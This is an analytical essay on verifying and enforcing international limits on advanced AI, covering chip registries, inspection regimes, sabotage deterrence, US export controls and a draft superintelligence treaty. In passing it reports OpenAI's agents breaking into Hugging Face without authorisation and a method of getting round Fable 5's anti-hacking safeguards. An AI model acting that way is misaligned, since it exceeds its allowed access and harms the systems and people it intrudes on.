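Most monitoring proposals start with compute because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *Summary* (2026) divides monitoring into finding out where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting AI systems can do.

A registry could track advanced chips by recording each one when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding undeclared data centres. A chip registry would be easier to start than most registries because few companies make the chips.

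A treaty could also require owners to declare their data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows what a ban on superintelligence might look like. It would make members declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have to report in advance any training run of more than 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Frontier models already need far more than 10²⁴ operations, so this treaty would stop their development. A milder agreement could use the same system with higher limits.

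Governments can partly check declarations without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph large building sites, and a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with a 150-megawatt supply can run at most 100,000 chips. These checks show roughly how much computing a country could do, but not what it uses the chips for.

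Inspectors on site could learn more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous monitoring of declared clusters, including their power use, heat and network traffic. It points out that governments already monitor many private businesses continuously. For example, federal inspectors examine every carcass in American slaughterhouses.

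The most ambitious idea is to prove that a training run followed the rules without showing anyone the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how this could work:

1. During training, trusted hardware turns the code, data and model into short strings called cryptographic commitments. The strings reveal nothing about the contents, but any change to the contents would produce a different string.
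2. The developer gives the strings to the inspectors and keeps the files.
3. Later, the files go into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Its computers confirm that the files match the strings.
4. The computers run the agreed tests on the files, and only the results leave the building.

Inspectors could also repeat parts of the training to check whether they get the same result, and compare the developer's declared computing power with readings from power sensors. Such checks would suit a rule that developers must test models before release, because inspectors need to know that the model a company tested is the one it is selling. They would not show that the test was good. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can comply perfectly with a technical rule that does little for safety.

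### What is ready and what is not

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power data and intelligence | The size and location of large data centres | In use now, but reveals little about what the chips are doing |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Whether insiders know of a violation | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Chip registry and declared data centres | Who has the chips | Simple in principle, but needs a body that can demand the information |
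| Power sensors and network monitors | Whether a site's activity matches its declaration | Some versions might take only months to build, but few have had serious tests |
| Proofs about training runs | Whether a run followed the rules | Still in research and development |
| New monitoring features inside chips | A detailed record of a chip's work | Several years away, and hard for a rival to trust |

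Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps after only a few. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warned that without much more research, cheats could probably get round the hardware methods. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

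*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that most of the feasible ones suited general monitoring or administrative enforcement. The ones that a treaty needed most, such as proofs of training and meters built into chips, were still in development in April 2026. The five years in Harack and colleagues' estimate start only when governments make a serious effort, so the longer they wait, the later the date becomes.

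Some promises may stay very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even after five years of work, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in major military operations is one such promise. Limits on research are also hard to check, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for checking such limits, but this work is at an early stage.

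### Pairs of rivals or a common inspectorate

Ten states that inspect each other in pairs need 45 separate arrangements, since *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, but they need only ten if they share one inspectorate.

| States | Arrangements in pairs | Arrangements with a common inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 |

With more than three states, a common inspectorate reduces the number of inspection arrangements needed, and the reduction grows quickly as the number of states rises. With three states the number stays the same, and with two the inspectorate only adds an extra party. As long as the United States and China are the only countries that can build the most capable models, this is an argument for letting them inspect each other.

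The count also treats every arrangement as equally important and difficult, although one between the United States and China would matter far more than one between Norway and Kenya, and would be much harder to negotiate. Many of the 45 pairs could do without inspections because the two states are allies or have no frontier AI. The amount of inspection work depends more on the number of data centres than on the number of states, so a common inspectorate would still need a large staff. But it could visit each site once, while nine foreign governments might each want to send a team.

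Trust matters more than the count. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could escape the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying and keeping everything else secret. Both sides would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that the other side had not planted spies in it, as happened in Iraq. A spy in a common inspectorate could steal secrets from all ten states. The neutral data centre is partly an attempt to solve this problem by having machines instead of people examine the secrets.

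Direct inspection between rivals has worked, but it depends on the rest of their relationship. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year. They paused the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). A dispute over Taiwan could similarly halt AI inspections between the United States and China. A shared inspectorate might survive such a dispute more easily because other states would also have a stake in it, though either power could still refuse to admit inspectors.

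### What the IAEA can and cannot inspect

The best historical test of a shared inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let it check all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. These checks, called safeguards, work like an audit. Each plant measures its uranium and plutonium and reports the amount, form and location. If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 100 and shipped 80, it should have 520. The agency treats eight kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a bomb.

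The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the reports it receives against its own inspections and other sources, including a database that collects news, scientific papers and other public material twice a day (Krawec, 2026). Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible versions for AI. She rates a complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre low on feasibility because no international body can demand one. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments scores high because researchers could build it without asking any government or company. Middle powers could pay for such a database now.

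For decades the IAEA mainly checked what states had declared. Its inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s and found the declared material in order, but after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had also been running a large secret nuclear programme. The agency's board then confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states declare far more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take samples and look for traces of nuclear material. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

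In 1992 the agency used its new methods in North Korea and found that its samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the inspectors could not force their way in, even though they had good evidence of a violation.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, are largely exempt from inspection. They have voluntarily made some civilian sites available, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only a few of them. President Johnson offered to open American sites in 1967 to reassure countries such as West Germany that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The treaty lets the five keep their weapons and sets no limit on their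 arsenals for the agency to check, and a full account of their plutonium would reveal military secrets. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have not joined the treaty, accept inspections only at particular sites.

An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect almost every country except the two that matter most. The IAEA can still do useful work because its main task is to stop new countries from getting the bomb. An AI agency would have to inspect the states that already lead, so the INF Treaty is a better precedent. The IAEA may also have depended on superpower goodwill more than its neutral status suggests. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that cooperation between the superpowers underpinned the whole non-proliferation system and that their growing rivalry is wearing it away.

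### Inspection under a hegemon and in a federation

A hegemon can monitor weaker states without a treaty because it has the best satellites and spies. The United States could also use its position in the chip supply chain to require records of where chips go. But a hegemon has little reason to let others monitor it. In 1998, at the height of American power, Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

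Monitoring in a unipolar order has a serious weakness if the hegemon also leads in AI, because the most dangerous systems would then be in laboratories that outsiders cannot inspect. Other countries would have to rely on the hegemon's own regulators, journalists and whistleblowers. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, so this would be less of a problem with a democratic hegemon than with a secretive one. A free press is still a poor substitute for inspectors, since it usually learns of an accident only after it has happened.

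In a federation, a single inspectorate would have a legal right to enter any relevant site, including those of the strongest member. Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, comes fairly close to this. Its treaty gives inspectors access at all times to places, records and people connected with civilian nuclear material, and if someone refuses them entry, the European Commission can ask the Court of Justice for an order. But France's weapons programme is exempt, so even this unusually close union of states excludes the most sensitive sites from inspection.

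The If Anyone Builds It draft falls between an ordinary treaty and a federation. A council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, and no member would have a veto. The United States or China could therefore have to admit inspectors after losing a vote. Both have a veto on the Security Council and would probably resist going without one on this council.

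A federation could also simplify inspection by reducing the number of AI projects. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024) doubt that every problem in verifying limits on advanced AI has a technical solution. They note that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. If only one joint project may train the largest models, inspectors mostly need to check that nobody else is training them, rather than judge the details of every run. Members would also have less to fear from inspections if they no longer expected to fight each other. But their companies would still have trade secrets, and an inspectorate that can enter any data centre would have great power. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting such monitoring to very large computing projects and requiring several parties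 to approve any action that follows.

### If training becomes cheaper

All these comparisons assume that dangerous AI needs a large number of chips in a few places. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the opposite, that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given number of chips could do. They concluded that verification could still work, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and powerful gaming chips might need controls too.

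A fixed limit on compute would also go out of date. Sixteen H100s take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but if researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the same chips could train it in about ten weeks. The draft treaty would let the head of its agency change the limits at once in an emergency, but the council would have to approve the change within 30 days. Every reduction would bring more universities and companies under inspection.

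Cheaper training would strengthen the case for a common inspectorate. If fifty states could build dangerous systems instead of two, bilateral inspection would require 1,225 arrangements rather than one. A hegemon would lose some of its advantage because satellites are much better at finding huge data centres than small ones. A federation's right of entry would be more useful, but its inspectors would have to visit thousands of ordinary businesses, and the trade-off between transparency and security would apply to citizens as well as states.

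The most advanced models may still need enormous data centres for some time, even as older capabilities become cheap. The United States and China could then continue to monitor each other's largest projects fairly well, while systems that were at the frontier a few years earlier became too widespread for anyone to count. Whether that is tolerable depends on how dangerous the older systems are, which should be assessed before they become cheap.

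## How rules are enforced

An agreement needs someone who can detect violations and someone who can make cheating worse for the violator than complying. In 1993 the IAEA had good evidence of a violation by North Korea but no means of acting on it. Who could enforce an agreement this way differs between world orders.

### The decision to cheat

Suppose a state that breaks an agreement gains *G* if it gets away with it, and loses *P* if the others catch it and stop it in time. Let *q* be the chance that they do. On average, cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qP*, while keeping the agreement counts as zero. Cheating does not pay if

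*q* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *P*).

If the gain from cheating is 100 and the penalty is 50, the others need at least a 67% chance of catching and stopping the cheat to deter cheating. If the penalty rises to 200, a 33% chance is enough. Heavy penalties can make up for poor inspections, but only if the gain is modest.

| Gain from cheating | Chance needed with a penalty of 50 | Chance needed with a penalty of 200 |
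|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 98% |

The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage moves a government down this table. Such an advantage would also make punishment harder, because nobody can impose sanctions on a state that already dominates them. The chance *q* is the probability that inspectors notice a violation multiplied by the probability that governments then stop it before it succeeds. If inspectors notice 80% of violations and governments then stop half of those in time, *q* is 40%, which is enough in one of the six cases in the table.

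A member that cheats can lose the benefits of membership on top of any other penalty. Suppose the other penalties amount to 50, and members receive chips and access to advanced AI worth 150. A cheat then stands to lose 200, and the other members can impose most of that loss by excluding it, without attacking anyone.

### Punishment by the other parties

Where no authority stands above states, the simplest way to punish a state for racing is to race in return. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 4 instead of 3. If the rival then races in every later round, the first state gets 2 a round instead of 3. Racing first therefore gains it 1 now and loses it 1 in each later round, so the threat works only if the state expects at least one later round on average. If *w* is the chance that each round leads to another, the expected number of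 later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), which reaches 1 when *w* is one half. Trade disputes easily meet this condition, but a race to superintelligence might not if a year of secret work could settle it.

Retaliating in kind is also harder to aim when there are many parties. If one of two states cheats and the other resumes its own development, only the cheat suffers. In a group of ten, a state that resumes development in response to a cheat adds to the danger for the eight that kept their word. Even between two powers, retaliation can end the agreement instead of restoring compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and in 2019, after years of fruitless complaints, it withdrew from the treaty.

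States can also leave an agreement lawfully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, so a member can build up nuclear skills under the treaty's protection, then withdraw and keep them. Data centres would pose the same problem for an AI agreement.

Economic sanctions can target only the state that breaks the rules, but their record is poor. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five. Both counts probably understate how well threats work, because when a threat succeeds, no sanctions are imposed and there is no case to count. But sanctions usually take years to work, and in a multipolar world the target can often find another supplier.

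The state that punishes a violation also bears the burden of doing so, while every other state shares the benefit. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that stopping a cheat is worth 2 to each state able to do it, and that a state gives up 1 by acting. If only one state can act, it always will. If two states can act and decide separately, each is tempted to leave it to the other, and in equilibrium each acts half the time. The chance that neither acts is then 25%. The chance that no state acts rises to 35% with three such states and 46% with ten. So adding potential enforcers can make enforcement less likely, unless they agree in advance who will act.

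### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more forceful kind of enforcement between rivals, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for superintelligence can expect its rivals to wreck the project. They would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, the threat should deter them all from starting such a project.

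Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can credibly threaten to stop a rival's superintelligence project. Sole possession of superintelligence might let a state disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, so the rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. Rivals also have the means to stop it, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The clearest trigger for action would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

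One objection is that the penalty may be too small. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, a state has little to lose by continuing, and *P* in the cheating condition is close to zero. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 5, sabotage would have to succeed at least 95% of the time to deter cheating.

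Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy can work even if it doesn't deter a state. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and refusing all talks would reveal its intentions. This reply is partly right, since a wrecked project is no danger whether or not its owner was deterred. But the owner can rebuild. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is still 67%.

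Another objection is that rivals may not see the project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM requires. David Abecassis of MIRI, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja summarise, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. The second answer is true but does not help their case much, because a threat fails if nobody knows when to carry it out, even if the alternatives are no better.

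A government also might not dare to carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that either country might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. In that case, the threat would become believable only when there was hardly any time left to act on it.

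*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if laboratories became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take it as an escalation. But weaker defences against a rival's saboteurs would also make theft easier. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint and resilience than on threats of preventive war.

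Nearly all of this debate concerns two powers, although under MAIM any rival that objects can try to disable a project. More rivals could make the threat stronger. If each has an independent 30% chance of detecting and stopping a forbidden project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66% with three rivals and 83% with five. But the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If each has a 5% chance in a given year of attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one mistaken attack that year is 23% with five rivals. The volunteer's dilemma makes attacks less likely, since each rival may wait for another to take the risk. Which effect is stronger depends on how frightened the rivals are, because frightened rivals will not wait and are also the most likely to attack by mistake.

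A third power may also have little AI of its own to lose. The United States and China can threaten each other's data centres, but neither can deter Russia that way. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Victims would also find it harder to identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because sabotage stops a project no matter who carries it out. But the victim still has to decide whom to blame. Between two powers the suspect is obvious, but among three, one could attack a second and let it retaliate against the third. The attack may not have come from a state at all. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no government had ordered it, and a similar accident during a crisis could look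 like the start of deliberate escalation.

### American chip controls

A hegemon does not face the volunteer's dilemma, because no other state could enforce the rules in its place. US controls on AI chips show how much a single enforcer can do, and how its other aims interfere with enforcement.

US controls on advanced chips for China date from October 2022. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by 2026 sellers needed a licence to ship such chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had announced a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted certain allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

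The rules still let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies from China or certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

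This authority still applies after the chips are sold. If a foreign data centre starts using American chips to serve Chinese customers above the limit, its owner must ask Washington for permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from their countries. The United States has this power over a data centre in Malaysia, without any treaty, because the data centre will want more chips.

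US enforcement has been patchy. The government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to act against it. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A hegemon may let a violation pass to protect its trade deals and summits.

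### Safety or advantage

American officials usually justify the controls on grounds of national security. When the Biden administration announced its rule, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said it would keep the most advanced AI out of the hands of "our foreign adversaries", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided and said it would do nothing for security. Bessent's argument in November 2026 equated safety with American advantage. He said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported.

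The design of the November rule suggests that advantage matters more than safety. The limit on computing power depends mainly on where a customer has its headquarters. Chinese developers face the same limit however good their safeguards are, while American developers do not face it even if their safeguards are poor. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those online shops use, but it does not offer more chips to companies that test their models properly.

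The controls could still make the race safer by accident. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, so a longer lead allows more caution. But being cut off may make the runner-up more hostile. If the controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the example shows that a longer lead does not by itself make the race safer.

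The export controls are also a weak penalty for breaking a safety agreement, because a threat to withhold chips deters a country only if it can get them by complying. China already cannot buy the best American chips, whatever it does about safety, so Washington has much less to threaten it with. Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits on training, but the offer would be worth less each year as China builds its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200s they could buy under licence.

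### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The order required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

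The government apparently acted out of concern for safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed to have learned of a way around the safeguards meant to stop people using one of the models, Fable 5, for hacking. The company thought the evidence was weak. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's letter didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge.

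The order did not fit the concern very well, because it covered only foreigners and an American hacker could have used the same trick. Export law may have been the fastest tool available. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying. No treaty organisation could act that fast. But the order restricted only who could use the models and did not limit the training of the next ones. A government that can act without giving its reasons can also act just as easily for bad ones. Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe releases, as long as the law set out a fair and open procedure.

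### Who punishes the hegemon

Small states have sometimes won legal cases against the United States, with little effect. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid compensation. Antigua won a case at the World Trade Organization over American restrictions on internet gambling, and in 2007 received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua, with fewer than 100,000 people, could not do much harm to the American economy, and the United States kept its restrictions.

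In the cheating condition, the hegemon's *P* is close to zero for any penalty that outsiders could impose. The main checks on it are its own courts, legislature, press and voters. These can be strong, but they answer to citizens of one country, who may care less about risks to foreigners. Even a weak common authority can penalize a powerful company, as the European Commission does when it fines American technology firms, but fining a great power is harder.

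### A treaty with force behind it

The draft treaty on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tries to set a penalty large enough to deter people from building superintelligence. The treaty is meant as an illustration, and its drafters say they are not experts in international law.

Besides banning large training runs, members would have to move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into declared sites within 120 days. They would stop making AI chips in any factory that inspectors could not monitor, and would normally refuse to sell the chips to non-members. They would also ban some research, such as work on training AI with consumer hardware. Before a medium-sized run, a developer would have to hand over its training code, and the treaty's agency could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

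A member that suspected another of a violation could demand an explanation, due within five days. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the member could ask the treaty's council for a challenge inspection. The suspected state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and might have to accept up to 20 such visits a year. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

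These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and the bombing of data centres. Except in an emergency, they are meant to be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

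The draft requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection, but oddly lets any single member with credible evidence launch an attack, which the council reviews only afterwards. This recreates the unilateralist's curse, because the member most easily alarmed can act for everyone. Requiring a vote before an attack would reduce the danger of a mistake but cause some delay. The draft presumably omits this requirement because a vote could come too late.

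A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. On paper, this prevents a withdrawal like North Korea's from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if the United States or China gave notice and kept its chips, the remaining members would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting it leave. A country whose cities were near the attack would also find it hard to keep its promise not to treat such attacks as aggression.

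*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments which understood the danger would not want to cheat. It says that people who expect cheating imagine a ruler who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The cheating condition shows how much the ruler's estimate of the danger matters. Suppose success is worth 100 to him and extinction costs him 1,000. If he thinks the chance of extinction is 5%, his average gain from cheating is 95 − 50, or 45, and a penalty of 50 would deter him only if the chance of catching and stopping him were at least about 47%. If he thinks it is 10%, his average gain is 90 − 100, or −10, and no penalty is needed to deter him.

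The argument is sound but incomplete. The treaty needs penalties for the rulers who are not convinced of the danger, and persuading all of them may be harder than persuading most. Even experts disagree widely about the risk.

### The strike on Iran

*If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that such enforcement can work. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise compare MAIM with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme.

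On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit three nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within two days. American intelligence analysts initially estimated that Iran's programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

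The case shows that a government will sometimes use force to stop another from acquiring a weapon, and that the response can stay limited. It is much weaker as a precedent for the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise its members to bomb each other, and a hegemon and its ally decided on the strike without approval from the IAEA or the Security Council. Iran was also far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons.

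Governments have been more careful with stronger targets. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor but chose to negotiate, partly because North Korean guns could have devastated Seoul.

After the bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The bombs had damaged the buildings, but the uranium might have been moved beforehand. The same could happen with AI, because a model's files are far easier to move than uranium. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips that take months or years to replace, which might be enough to halt a large training run, but it could also end the inspections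 that had revealed the project.

### Experiments on punishment

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people can enforce cooperation on each other without a central authority. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four and gave each 20 units of money. Each unit a student paid into a common project returned 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. Without punishment, contributions fell over time. When students could pay one unit to reduce another member's money by three, many punished free-riders, even though they would never meet them again, and contributions rose.

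This looks encouraging for a world without a central enforcer only if those who are punished don't retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis found in 2008 that when they could strike back, people punished less and cooperation broke down. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities the same year. In some of them, people often punished others who had contributed *more* than they had themselves, which cancelled much of the benefit. Great powers can strike back too, and they can do far more damage than students in an experiment.

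Central punishment avoids some of these feuds, but people have to accept the authority and pay for it. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) studied more than 1,500 Ugandan farmers and found that they contributed more when one person had the power to punish, and most when they had elected that person rather than had one chosen by lottery. Getting people to pay is harder, because when everyone is behaving well, a standing enforcer seems like a waste of money and each member is tempted to stop contributing. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) found that people preferred a common punishment fund to punishing each other individually when the fund also penalised those who refused to pay into it. A federation with taxes would have the power to penalise members who don't pay, which a voluntary UN agency would lack.

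A central enforcer can be local rather than global. In *A Bottom-Up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons* (2013), Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated both kinds, with climate change in mind. Members of small groups decide whether to contribute towards preventing a disaster, and if too few do, the group may lose what it has. Some members also pay for an institution that fines free-riders, which forms only if enough of them pay. Over time, members copy whatever seems to work for others. Local institutions, each covering one group, greatly increased cooperation, mainly when people thought the risk was low. A single global institution increased it only slightly at best.

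The result supports starting with small coalitions, especially while the US government plays down the danger. But in the simulation, a group that cooperates protects itself whatever the other groups do. This is roughly true of some AI risks, as when a hospital network demands secure software from its suppliers, but not of a superintelligence that escapes from a laboratory that is outside the coalition and that the local institution therefore cannot fine.

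## How shared safety standards spread

Some rules hold without an enforcer. Once most drivers on a road keep to the right, the rest do the same to avoid a crash. Some of the standards that AI safety needs work this way, such as a common scale for the severity of accidents or a common format for test results. States gain from adopting a shared standard and from continuing to follow it, but they may fight over whose standard to adopt.

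### The standards game

Suppose the United States and China each have a procedure for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Both would rather share one procedure, so that they could compare results and developers would have to test only once. But each wants the shared procedure to be its own, because its laboratories know it and its companies already pass it. In the table, 4 is again the best outcome and 1 the worst, and the American number comes first.

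| | China uses the American test | China uses the Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| The US uses the American test | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| The US uses the Chinese test | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If both use the American test, neither gains by switching alone. The United States would fall from 4 to 1, and China from 3 to 2. The same is true, with the roles reversed, if both use the Chinese test. Either agreement therefore holds without penalties, unlike restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. But the two sides disagree about which outcome is best, whereas in the stag hunt they agree.

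Each side may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. If the numbers measure value, in one equilibrium each side sticks to its own test three-quarters of the time. They then share a test only 37.5% of the time, and each gets 2.5 on average. A side would get 3 if it simply gave in and both used the other's test. Both would do better still by tossing a coin to choose the test, which is worth 3.5 to each on average, or by using the American procedure for one kind of danger and the Chinese for another.

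When standards compete, the one with more users often wins. In 1884, delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a common line of zero longitude. They chose Greenwich, mainly because most of the world's shipping already used charts based on it. France abstained and kept Paris time until 1911, when a law adopted Greenwich time without naming it, by defining French time as Paris time minus nine minutes and 21 seconds.

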